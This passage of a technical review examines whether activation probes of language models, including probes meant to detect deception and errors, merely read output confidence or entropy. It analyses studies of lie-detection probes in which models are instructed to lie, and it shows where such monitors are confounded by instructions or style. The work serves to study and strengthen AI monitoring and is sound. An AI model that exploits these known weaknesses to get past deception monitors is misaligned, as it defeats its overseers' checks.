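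If each variable is scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the residuals are $P - r_{PC}\,C$ and $L - r_{LC}\,C$. Their covariance is the numerator, and their variances are the two factors under the square root.

Suppose the correlation is 0.55 between probe and loss, 0.60 between probe and confidence, and 0.70 between loss and confidence. The numerator is $0.55 - 0.42 = 0.13$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.51} \approx 0.57$, so the partial correlation is about 0.23. If the probe predicted loss only through confidence, its raw correlation with loss would be 0.42 and the partial correlation would be zero.

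This works only if $C$ captures confidence fully. Suppose the probe reads the model's true confidence and nothing else, true confidence has a correlation of 0.70 with loss, and the researcher's measure has a correlation of 0.90 with true confidence. If the measure relates to loss only through true confidence, its correlation with loss is 0.63. The partial correlation is then

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.90 \times 0.63}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.81)(1 - 0.397)}} \approx 0.39.$$

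A probe that detects only confidence would therefore appear to detect much more, so the choice of control matters in the studies below.

### Probes for per-token loss

In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) applied regression to both the target and the score. He used linear probes on a middle-layer activation to predict how badly the model will do on the next token of a Wikipedia article.

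He first fits a regression that predicts each token's loss from the max softmax and the activation's norm. He then trains the probe to label a token 1 if its loss is higher than the regression predicts and 0 otherwise. On held-out text, he computes the partial correlation between the probe's score and the loss, controlling for the same two variables. He uses Spearman correlations, which replace every value by its rank, so that a few tokens with enormous losses cannot dominate the result.

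The table gives the correlation between probe and loss in three models as the controls change.

| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Max softmax | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Max softmax and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Nonlinear function of both | 0.319 | 0.259 | 0.120 |
| Max softmax, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

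In all three models, max softmax accounts for most of the drop and the norm for almost none. Across 14 models from six families, the two controls together removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average (range 43.8% to 75.8%).

Carmichael's nonlinear check allows for a curved relationship between confidence and loss by training a small neural network to predict loss from max softmax and norm, then using its prediction as the control. This control removed slightly less of the correlation than the standard controls did, so curvature does not explain the correlation that remains.

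### Why entropy is the better control for loss

Distributions with the same max softmax can have different entropies, so no function of max softmax, however flexible, can recover the output entropy. A probe that reads only entropy could therefore pass a control for max softmax.

Entropy is also more closely related to loss. If a model's probabilities were exactly right, its average loss over many tokens with the same predicted distribution would equal the entropy of that distribution, so no probe could predict average loss better than entropy does. This holds only approximately for ranks, but it suggests controlling for entropy from the start.

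Adding output confidence as a control lowers the correlation in Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.240 to 0.103. Together, the three controls remove 84% of the raw correlation in that model and 59% in GPT-2.

These results may understate what a probe can find beyond entropy. Carmichael subtracted only max softmax and norm from the training target, so his probes could still fit it better by learning entropy. A probe trained with entropy also subtracted from the target might keep more of its correlation.

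### The trained final-layer control

Entropy is only one summary of the output. For a broader control, Carmichael trained a neural network with 64 hidden units to predict the loss from the model's last-layer activation. He then used its prediction as a third control, alongside max softmax and norm. The model computes all its output probabilities from that activation, so the network could in principle learn any feature of the output that helps predict loss.

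At layer 8 of GPT-2, this control lowered the partial correlation from 0.288 to 0.140. Widening the network to as many as 512 hidden units left the result stable in Qwen 2.5 7B. Carmichael concludes that the middle-layer probe captures information that the output-side predictors do not.

The remaining correlation of 0.140 is small, corresponding to about 2% of the remaining variance in the ranks. This correlation also does not prove that the final layer lacks the information. GPT-2 has about 50,000 output probabilities, and a small network may not learn to compute their entropy from the activation.

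The Qwen result suggests that the trained network missed some of the information about loss that entropy carries. In the 7B model, a correlation of 0.137 remained after controlling for the network's prediction, but only 0.103 remained after controlling for entropy. If the network had captured all of that information, its prediction should have removed at least as much of the correlation as entropy did. Controlling for both would be a stricter test than controlling for either alone.

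### Is the result circular?

Carmichael subtracts confidence from the target and then subtracts the same quantities again when he scores the probe. He uses six tests to answer the possible objection that this procedure might produce a positive result whatever the activations contain.

One test fits the regression on separate documents, in case fitting it on the probe's own training text created the signal. In four models, this changed the partial correlation by at most 0.017. Two more tests use probes that should show no signal. Probes with random weights scored close to zero in most models. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014 on GPT-2, compared with 0.292 for the real labels.

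Carmichael also points out that the same procedure gives only 0.091 on Llama 3.2 3B, so it does not produce a strong signal in every model. This result and the one with shuffled labels are good evidence that the procedure did not create the signal from nothing.

The other two tests are weaker. In one, four simple statistics of the activation failed to predict loss once he applied the controls, but two of them had to score about zero. These were the norm, which is itself one of the controls, and the sum of squared coordinates, which is the norm squared and therefore has the same ranks.

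In the last test, a probe trained on C4, a large collection of web text, failed on Qwen 2.5 7B, with a correlation of −0.029. A probe trained on Wikipedia text scored 0.191 on C4 with the same model, so the C4 activations did contain the signal, but the probe trained on C4 failed to detect it. Carmichael suggests that C4's more varied text makes the labels noisier.

None of the six tests rules out leftover confidence, because shuffling the labels destroys that signal too. The labels still depend on confidence because a linear regression removes only the linear part of the relationship. For example, at tokens where max softmax is 0.99, the loss is $-\log 0.99 \approx 0.01$ when the most likely token is correct. If the regression predicts a loss above 0.01 there, about 99% of these tokens get the label 0 in a well-calibrated model. If it predicts less, all of them get the label 1. High confidence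 nearly determines the label in both cases.

The second subtraction, at scoring, is therefore necessary. The nonlinear control and the final-layer control address the concern about leftover confidence better than the six tests do.

### Differences between models

The controls also change the comparison between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they removed 75.8% of the raw correlation and left 0.093, which implies a raw value of about 0.38. A researcher who saw only the raw value might have concluded that the probe was useful. In Mistral 7B, which has the same number of layers and the same activation size, the controlled correlation was 0.313.

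Carmichael's main claim is that a model's architecture and training determine whether this signal survives. His best evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models trained on nearly the same data with the same general recipe. Three Pythia models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) scored between 0.100 and 0.106, while six models with other configurations scored between 0.208 and 0.382.

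He also followed two of these models through training. Both have activations with 2,048 coordinates.

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and attention heads | 16 and 8 | 24 and 16 |
| Controlled correlation at step 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| Controlled correlation at step 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| Controlled correlation at step 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| Controlled correlation at the end | 0.246 | 0.106 |
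| Perplexity at the end | 20.6 | 18.4 |

The larger model ended with better predictions but a weaker signal. However, its correlation was 0.214 at step 64,000, so the size of the difference depends partly on when training stops. Depth and the number of heads also change together in the three low-scoring models, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

A low controlled correlation can also mean that the probe had too little data. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the correlation stayed near 0.15 with up to 450 training tokens per coordinate and rose to 0.215 with 600. The runs with less data agreed closely with one another, so repeating them would not have revealed the problem. Carmichael used more than a million tokens for the two larger Llama models, so this explanation is less likely for them.

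### Errors that confidence misses

If a probe captures information that output confidence does not, it should flag errors that a confidence monitor misses. Carmichael counts a token as an error if its loss is above the median, so half of all tokens are errors. The probe and the confidence monitor each flag a fixed share of tokens, and he computes the percentage of all errors that only the probe flags.

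| | Controlled correlation | 10% flagged | 20% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking on GPT-2 | – | 8.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-2 124M | 0.288 | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 11.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | 9.7% | 12.0% |

The random ranking matters because any monitor that disagrees with confidence will catch some errors that the confidence monitor misses. A random 10% of tokens contains 10% of the errors. The 8.1% figure implies that the confidence monitor already catches 19% of the errors, since $0.10 \times (1 - 0.19) = 0.081$. Errors make up half of all tokens, so a monitor that flags 10% of tokens can catch at most 20% of the errors.

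The GPT-2 probe therefore beats a random ranking by 2.7 percentage points at the first setting and 1.9 at the second. When each probe flags 10% of tokens, the Llama probe finds nearly as many errors as the Qwen probe, even though its controlled correlation is much lower. These counts are therefore of little use for judging whether a probe detects anything beyond confidence.

Carmichael then applied the Wikipedia-trained probes to question answering, using three models and three benchmarks. When the probe and the confidence monitor each flagged 20% of the questions, the probe caught errors that the monitor missed, and these made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors in seven of the nine combinations. His abstract describes this as about one in eight. He did not compute a random baseline for these tasks, and he acknowledges that the rates are close to the 13.0% that a random ranking reached on GPT-2.

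The probes also failed to detect confident false answers on TruthfulQA, the errors that matter most for such a monitor, with AUROCs of 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 in the three models. Predicting the loss on individual tokens evidently does not help much in detecting fluent falsehoods.

### Lying and entropy

Researchers had a reason to suspect that deception probes detect confidence. Psychological research suggests that lying takes people more mental effort than telling the truth. Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, looked for something similar in language models. A model performs the same number of operations on every pass (*An information theoretic study of lying in LLMs*, a forum post about the study), so extra effort cannot appear as extra computation.

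They used the *logit lens*, which applies the unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer. This gives a probability distribution over next tokens, as if the model had stopped at that layer. The distribution's entropy was higher when models constructed lies, and the distribution approached the final output sooner when models told the truth.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes a Llama model instructed to lie about the capital of Australia. At one position near the end of the prompt, the late-layer distribution favoured the true answer, Canberra, and had an entropy of about 2. Two tokens later, the distribution was divided among New York, Sydney and Perth, and its entropy was about 6. The two measurements come from different positions in the same prompt, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of lying.

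If lying usually raises entropy, a probe trained to detect deception could succeed by reading entropy alone.

### Testing deception probes for entropy

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested this explanation on four Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. It used three datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples. The first contains factual questions with a system prompt that tells the model to answer honestly or to lie, the second uses role-play that calls for deception, and the third contains answers that contradict the model's estimated beliefs. The probes read the activation at the last token of the response.

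Kumar reports that he set his predictions before collecting data. If the probes detect entropy, the rank correlation between probe score and entropy should exceed 0.8, and removing entropy from the activations should lower the AUROC by more than 0.10. If the probes capture something else, the AUROC should stay above 0.70 after the removal.

To remove entropy in the standard way, the researcher predicts each coordinate of the activation from the entropy $H$ and keeps the residual:

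$$e_j = h_j - a_j - b_j H.$$

Each $e_j$ then has zero correlation with entropy in the data used for the fit. The same is true of every weighted sum of the $e_j$, so no linear probe on the residuals can produce a score that correlates with entropy in those data.

The entropy explanation failed in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest correlation between score and entropy was 0.454 in size. Six of the correlations were positive and six negative. Removing entropy lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004, and the lowest AUROC afterwards was 0.97. (Kumar's text gives the minimum as 0.985, but his detailed results include 0.9705.)

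The difference in entropy between the classes supports the same conclusion more directly. It was largest in the 1B model on the belief dataset, where Cohen's $d$ was −0.98. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.9999 there, while a classifier that uses only entropy would reach about 0.76 if entropies are roughly normal with equal spread.

This case also produced the correlation of 0.454, which does not show that the probe partly reads entropy. When a score takes one value for each of two equally sized classes, its correlation with a variable that differs between them is $d / \sqrt{d^2 + 4}$. For $d = 0.98$, that is 0.44, so a perfect deception detector that did not use entropy would show almost the same correlation.

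Lying also did not consistently raise entropy. Seven of the 12 comparisons showed a statistically clear difference, and deceptive responses had higher entropy in only three of those seven. On factual questions, the 4B model had an average entropy of 3.02 when told to lie and 2.40 when told to be honest, while the 27B model averaged 0.09 when told to lie and 0.21 when told to be honest. Dombrowski and Corlouer's finding may depend on the model, the task or the layer.

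### Which entropy Kumar measured

Kumar measured entropy with the logit lens at the probe's own layer, rather than from the model's actual output. In eight of the 12 combinations, the average entropy was between 10.7 and 11.9. If these values are in nats, the logit lens distribution at those layers was close to uniform, since an even split over Gemma 3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens would give 12.5 nats. The distribution would then contain little information about what the model was going to output, let alone how confident it was.

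Kumar also measured entropy after the last token of the response, where the model mostly has to predict that the response is over. Entropy there need not reflect the model's confidence in the answer it has just given. Kumar did not measure that confidence, so a deception probe could track it and still pass his test.

### Reading the instruction instead

Kumar's data contain a more likely explanation for these probes' success. When the models were told to lie about factual questions, 29% to 41% of their "deceptive" responses still contained the correct answer, depending on the model. Kumar scored the probes separately on successful and failed lies.

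| AUROC | Model gave a false answer | Model gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The probe's scores are the same whether or not the model actually lied, so Kumar infers that the probe detects the deceptive prompt. It may be detecting an intention to deceive, or only the instruction to lie. Kumar checked the answers crudely, by searching each response for the reference answer, but errors in that check are unlikely to hide a large difference.

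The instruction is a confound in lie detection, and entropy regression cannot remove it. In the 27B model, average entropy differed little between the two prompts, so subtracting entropy leaves almost all the information about which prompt the model received.

Writing style seems to be another confound. Kumar told the models to answer as a pirate, in slang, or in one of six other styles, and applied the original probes without retraining. In the 27B model, the average AUROC fell to 0.485. When he trained new probes on the original data and four of the styles, they averaged 0.983 on the other four. The prompts still differed in whether they told the model to lie, so the new probes may only detect that instruction in more styles.

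The probes also transferred badly between datasets. The 27B model's probe for factual questions scored 0.147 on the belief dataset, far below chance. Such poor transfer is hard to reconcile with a single general signal for deception, and entropy is not needed to explain it.

### What linear residualisation leaves behind

A probe can depend entirely on entropy and still pass both of Kumar's tests. Suppose two honest responses have entropies of 1 and 3, and two deceptive ones both have an entropy of 2. Let one coordinate of the activation equal $(H - 2)^2$, where $H$ is the response's entropy.

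| | Entropy $H$ | Coordinate $(H-2)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Honest response 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest response 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Deceptive response 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Deceptive response 2 | 2 | 0 |

The coordinate separates the classes perfectly and contains only information about entropy. But its correlation with entropy is zero, so the regression subtracts only the coordinate's average, and the AUROC stays at 1.

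Including $H^2$ as a second control would fix this example, because the coordinate equals $H^2 - 4H + 4$. Other nonlinear patterns would need other terms, but dividing entropy into bins and subtracting each bin's average activation handles most of them if each bin contains enough examples. Plotting the probe's score against entropy would reveal a curve like this one.

If the researcher retrains the probe on the residuals, a small drop in AUROC is also weak evidence that the original probe ignored entropy, because the new probe can switch to other information that separates the classes equally well. Kumar found that probes needed several principal components to do well, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.80 for one component and above 0.90 for five. With the signal spread over several components, removing one confounded part might lower the AUROC very little. The low correlations between score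 and entropy are therefore an important part of his argument.

Regression can also remove too much. If deception raises entropy, subtracting entropy also removes some of the evidence of deception. A later section covers simulations in which brain-imaging researchers studied this and other biases of confound regression.

### Why loss and deception give different results

Controlling for confidence removed more than half of the signal in Carmichael's study and almost none in Kumar's. These results are compatible because the two targets relate to confidence differently.

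Loss depends on confidence by definition. If the model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 and that token is correct, the loss is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$. If a different token is correct, its probability was at most 0.1, so the loss is at least 2.3. A probe that learns confidence will therefore always predict loss to some extent, and a loss probe that did not depend on confidence would have been surprising.

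No such formula connects confidence to deception. In Kumar's factual dataset, the label records which instruction the researcher gave the model before it produced any output. A model can lie with high confidence or tell the truth with low confidence, so any difference in entropy between the classes has to be measured. In his data, the difference was usually small and changed direction.

Training order falls between the two. It has no mathematical connection to confidence, but fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers it teaches, and the model may forget older ones. A recency probe therefore needs the control more than a deception probe does, and Carmichael's figure of 60% is not evidence of how much a recency probe would lose.

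The studies also subtracted different measures of confidence. Carmichael used the model's real output probabilities at the token whose loss he wanted to predict, while Kumar used an intermediate distribution after the response had ended. Kumar's measure is weaker, which could explain part of the contrast.

Each study is a single-author preprint, and neither seems to have been independently replicated as of October 2026. Carmichael tested 26 models from seven families, but Kumar tested only Gemma 3. Both have released their code. A replication of Kumar's test could measure the entropy of the actual output while the model writes its answer, and use responses in which the model deceives without being told to in a system prompt.

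## Comparing probes with output-only predictors, and building data that separates the two

A researcher can give confidence to the probe as an input instead of subtracting it. They train one predictor on the model's output probabilities alone and another on those probabilities plus the activation. They then credit the activation only with any improvement in predictions on new examples. Carmichael's final-layer control had the same aim, but this method compares predictions directly.

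### Crediting only the gain

Comparing the performance of a predictor trained on the output with that of one trained on the activation is a shortcut that fails when the two inputs are informative about different examples.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Output confidence perfectly predicts whether an answer is right for 80% of the answers and is uninformative for the other 20%. One coordinate of the activation separates right from wrong answers within that 20% and is zero for the other 80%.

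| Input | Accuracy | Remaining uncertainty (bits per answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 90% | 0.2 |
| Activation only | 60% | 0.8 |
| Both | 100% | 0 |

The activation alone does 30 points worse than confidence, which looks like a failed probe. Yet adding it to confidence corrects every remaining error.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define the gain formally. Let $B$ be the baseline input, $h$ the activation and $\text{Perf}$ a measure of how well a trained probe does on new data. The quantity of interest is

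$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

The square brackets join two vectors into one. The zeros replace the activation, so both probes have the same number of inputs. If $\text{Perf}$ is the negative of the log loss, the difference estimates

$$I_V(h \to Y \mid B) = H_V(Y \mid B) - H_V(Y \mid B, h),$$

where $Y$ is the property and $H_V$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in a chosen family $V$ can reach. In the example, with linear probes as the family, the gain is $0.2 - 0 = 0.2$ bits. The shortcut would give $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ bits.

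Hewitt and Liang suggested that some differences between a network's layers might only reflect how easily a probe can identify the word. Hewitt and colleagues tested this using each word's context-free embedding as the baseline. In ELMo, the first contextual layer scored higher than the second on parts of speech with the shortcut, at 0.20 bits against 0.16. The conditional version gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap came from information already in the embedding.

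### What the baseline should include

The choice of family matters because a linear predictor cannot compute entropy from raw logits, as the earlier two-answer example showed. If the activation contains a direction that tracks entropy, a linear probe will do better with both the activation and the logits as inputs than with the logits alone. The activation only makes the entropy easier to read, since the logits already determine it.

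Hewitt and colleagues intend their measure to count this kind of improvement, because they want to know what a network has made accessible. To avoid counting it, a researcher who wants to rule out confidence should give the baseline the entropy, the max softmax and the log-probability of the answer as separate inputs, or use a more flexible predictor.

A weak baseline can make a probe look better than it is. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, predicted whether Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters would get hard mathematics problems right. Their baseline used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, rather than output probabilities. A classifier built from decision trees did better on these features than logistic regression, so they compared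 the probe with the tree-based classifier.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both models, while the text features reached 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger one. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that a probe had to beat the text features by 0.05 AUROC to count as using information from the activations, and this one did not. But adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC, and the 95% interval for the increase excluded zero. The activations therefore seem to contain some information that these text features miss, although the probe alone is only slightly better than the text features.

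In their other task, finding the step at which a failing solution became unrecoverable, no single probe did better than a simpler baseline that used only the length of the reasoning.

### An audit of routing entropy in vision models

In the Attention Residuals design, each layer takes a weighted mix of earlier layers' outputs instead of a fixed sum, with weights that depend on the input. A layer's *routing entropy* is high when it spreads those weights evenly, which is easy to interpret as uncertainty. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether routing entropy predicts a model's errors better than max softmax alone.

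All of their models classify images, so the results may not carry over to language models. The main results come from 24 training runs of two small vision transformers, Swin-Tiny and DeiT-Small, on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets. A third model, ViT-B/16, appears only in a side analysis.

Three versions of a predictor were trained to estimate whether the model had classified an image correctly. All three received the max softmax. The first also received the image's own routing entropies (between 8 and 23 numbers, depending on the model), the second received the routing entropies of a different image, and the third received zeros. The table gives differences in log loss, in thousandths of a nat per image. Negative values mean that the version with the image's own routing entropies had the lower loss.

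| Real routing entropies compared with | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled routing entropies | −0.30 | −0.54 to −0.10 |
| Confidence only | +1.28 | +0.45 to +2.36 |

Using the real routing entropy values predicted errors better than using shuffled ones, but worse than using confidence alone. Someone who had run only the shuffled comparison would have concluded that routing entropy helps predict errors.

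The two differences imply that adding shuffled values raised the loss by about 1.58 thousandths. Useless inputs raise the loss because the predictor fits noise in them. The real values raised it slightly less, perhaps only because they correlate with confidence and partly repeat it. Shuffling breaks that correlation, so a lower loss with real values than with shuffled ones is not evidence that the real values carry information beyond confidence.

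Liang and colleagues also matched images on confidence by sorting the test images into 15 confidence bins and, within each bin, comparing accuracy between images with low and high routing entropy. One Swin-Tiny run gave a *p*-value of 0.038, but two repeats with different random seeds gave 0.48 and 0.70. None of the 30 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing.

The result was unclear when the baseline received all the logits instead of only the max softmax. The real routing entropies did worse by 0.87 thousandths, with an interval from −0.05 to +2.46. Testing against all the logits is a different question from testing against confidence, not just a harder one. For example, if a prediction is right exactly when a random bit in the routing equals a random bit in the logits, the routing bit predicts correctness perfectly when combined with the logits, even though it predicts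 nothing by itself.

### How small a gain the comparison can detect

A predictor with more inputs is harder to fit, so a real gain can disappear. Liang and colleagues make this precise. The measured gain is the loss of the confidence-only predictor minus the loss of the predictor with routing, and it works out as

$$\text{measured gain} = I(T; R \mid c) - (e_{\text{routing}} - e_{\text{confidence}}).$$

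Here $I(T; R \mid c)$ is the information that routing $R$ adds about correctness $T$ once confidence $c$ is known, and each $e$ is how far a fitted predictor falls short of the best possible one. If routing adds 0.001 nats but raises the shortfall by 0.0023 nats, the predictor with routing does 0.0013 nats worse than the one without it.

To measure the problem, they simulated labels in which routing had an effect of known size, then checked how much of the ideal gain the predictor achieved. The largest effect was 0.010 nats per image. For images the model gets right half the time, this is like using routing to split them into groups with 57% and 43% accuracy. The predictor achieved 24% to 59% of the ideal gain, depending on the model and image collection.

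Halving the effect to 0.005 nats corresponds to groups with 55% and 45% accuracy. At this size, the predictor recovered 6% to 32% of the gain in three of the four settings. In the fourth, DeiT-Small on CIFAR-100, it did worse than confidence alone, even though the effect was real. The audit is therefore good evidence against a large routing effect in these models but weak evidence against one this small.

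The problem is probably worse for activation probes, which add thousands of inputs instead of about twenty. One remedy is to add only the probe's score, computed on examples outside its training set, as a single extra input. Another is to hold the output-only predictor fixed and train a probe on the activations only to correct it. Liang and colleagues tried a version of this correction method on simulated CIFAR-100 labels, where it recovered 8% of a 0.010-nat gain for Swin-Tiny and 23% for DeiT-Small. They did not go on to use it on real labels because they had required an average of at least 25% first.

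### Dividing explained variance

Researchers sometimes divide the credit among all the predictors instead. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B on sums written in words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two". They predicted which sums the model would get right from five measurements:

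- the scores of two probes, which read different parts of the model
- the average log-probability of the model's answer
- the entropy of its next-token probabilities just before it answered
- *circuit loading*, which measures how strongly the problem engages the units that matter most for sums written in digits

They entered all five predictors into a linear regression and used the LMG method to divide its $R^2$, the share of variance it explains, among them. LMG adds the predictors one at a time, records how much each raises $R^2$, and averages over every possible order. Suppose entropy alone explains 30% of the variance, a probe alone explains 20%, and together they explain 35%. The probe adds 20 points if it enters first and 5 if it enters second, so its share is 12.5 points. Entropy's share is the other 22.5 points.

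| Share of variance in correctness | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 11.9% | 20.4% | 11.1% |
| Circuit loading | 11.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |

Circuit loading matched or exceeded both probes in all three languages, so entropy explained more variance than either probe did. The comparison put the probes at a disadvantage, because de Varda and colleagues trained them on sums in digits, where they reached cross-validated AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.92, and applied them to sums in words without retraining. The two probes also read the same layer, so they probably capture some of the same information and split the variance it explains.

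Dividing the explained variance between a probe and entropy cannot rule out a confound. If the probe's score were an exact copy of entropy and each explained 20% of the variance alone, the method would give each a share of 10%, even though adding the probe to entropy would explain no more variance. In the example above, the method gives the probe a share of 12.5%, but adding the probe to entropy explains only 5 percentage points more.

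The regression coefficients are more relevant because each one measures a predictor's contribution with the other four held fixed. Circuit loading remained statistically significant in every language, so it added information beyond the probes and the linear effects of the two confidence measures.

### Calibration error and information

A monitor's score is more useful if people can read it as a probability. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies by grouping predictions with similar probabilities and averaging the gap between the two within each group. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Lower is better for both. *Platt scaling* improves calibration by passing the score $s$ through a fitted curve, $\text{sigmoid}(as + b)$.

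*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared two probes of Qwen3.5 9B's activations with four output-based signals for predicting whether a model's answer was correct.

| Signal | ECE, raw | ECE, rescaled | Brier, raw | Brier, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural network probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
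| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| "Computed confidence" | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |

Before rescaling, the neural network probe had the lowest calibration error. After rescaling, all four output-based signals had lower calibration error than either probe. The linear probe still had the best Brier score, but it beat computed confidence by only 0.003.

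The change in calibration error is weak evidence about which signal contains more information. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the examples in the same order, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. A useless signal can also be perfectly calibrated. If 28% of answers are correct, a predictor that always outputs 0.28 has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence signals on 842 questions, 28% of which were answered correctly. The models' stated confidence had a low calibration error because it stayed near the average accuracy. Agreement among repeated answers had a higher calibration error, but it separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well and had the lowest Brier score. The medical probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register,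 Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) also ranked statements well, but their average calibration error was still 0.135 after Platt scaling.

Shi and colleagues caution that pooling datasets can hide the error within each one. Rescaling output-based signals on three other models lowered the error across all datasets together to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the error within individual datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

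AUROC is more informative for comparing signals. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe trained on one set of trivia questions had a higher AUROC than the model's stated confidence, and rescaling could not have closed that gap. But stated confidence can differ from the model's output probabilities, so this result does not rule out output entropy as an explanation for the probe's performance.

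### True statements that are unlikely

A researcher can also avoid the statistical adjustment by choosing examples in which the property and the confound disagree. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) does this for truth and likelihood in LLaMA-2 models. True statements are usually more probable as text, so a truth probe might detect probability instead of truth. Adding "not" reverses the relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" as the most probable country, even though it makes the statement false.

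| Statements | Correlation between truth and log-probability |
|---|---|
| A city is in a country | +0.85 |
| A city is not in a country | −0.63 |
| A Spanish word means an English word | +0.95 |
| A Spanish word does not mean an English word | −0.89 |

A probe that detects only likelihood should be accurate on the ordinary statements and score below 50% on the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark confirmed this by training probes on 10,000 pieces of non-factual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. These probes were accurate on the ordinary Spanish statements and worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood were negatively correlated.

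Tests on the other datasets vary in value. Probes trained on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on the ordinary Spanish statements in the two larger models. This shows that the probes transfer to a new topic, but a likelihood probe would also do well there, because truth and likelihood almost coincide in those statements. Success on the negated statements is much stronger evidence that a probe tracks truth. Probes trained only on ordinary city statements did worse on negated Spanish statements than probes trained on both ordinary and negated city statements, so the narrower training set had probably taught them something other than truth.

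Mixing the two kinds of statement works because their likelihood differences nearly cancel. If true and false statements are equally common, a correlation of $r$ between truth and log-probability means that the two groups' average log-probabilities differ by $2r$ standard deviations. For cities, the differences are 1.70 and −1.26, which average 0.22. For Spanish words, they are 1.90 and −1.78, which average 0.06. A probe trained on an equal mixture can therefore gain little from likelihood, and the researcher doesn't need to discard examples or fit a regression.

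The design separates truth only from features whose correlation with truth reverses under negation. Marks and Tegmark note that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Likelihood is also not the only feature whose correlation reverses. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a probe that fails on negated statements could be detecting association instead. Finally, Marks and Tegmark measured the probability of the statement's text, whereas the previous section's deception study measured entropy after the response had ended, so controlling for one does not control for the other.

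How strongly such features compete with truth depends on the model. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, both kinds separated along the same direction.

The same approach could work for training order. A researcher could train the early group of aliases for more epochs until the model answered questions about them more confidently than questions about the late group. A probe that detects confidence would then label the early group as late. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that extra training moved a group towards the recent end, but they did not use it to separate confidence from recency in this way.

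### When uncertainty is the target

Controlling for output uncertainty is a mistake when the probe is supposed to measure that uncertainty. *Semantic entropy* is the uncertainty in the meaning of a model's answers. To compute it, a researcher samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and takes the entropy over the groups. If six of ten answers mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Nice, the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. If all ten mean Paris but are worded differently, the semantic entropy is zero, although the model may be quite uncertain about the wording.

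Sampling many answers takes a lot of compute, so *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) trains linear probes to predict from the activations of a single pass whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low. It also tests activations from just before the model begins its answer. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which builds on this method to detect false claims by models that answer from retrieved documents, reports that replacing sampling with a probe loses about 10% of precision.

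The probe is meant to detect uncertainty, so uncertainty is not a confound here. Regressing output entropy out of these activations, or balancing the classes on it, would remove much of that signal. Question length or topic could still be confounds if questions with high semantic entropy tend to be longer or to come from a few subjects.

An output-only baseline still has a practical use for such a probe. If next-token entropy predicts semantic entropy equally well, there is no need to read the activations. The same applies to a monitor whose only purpose is to flag wrong answers. Its users need to know whether it catches more errors than the output probabilities do, but not whether it detects confidence or something else.

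## What brain-imaging research shows about the controls themselves

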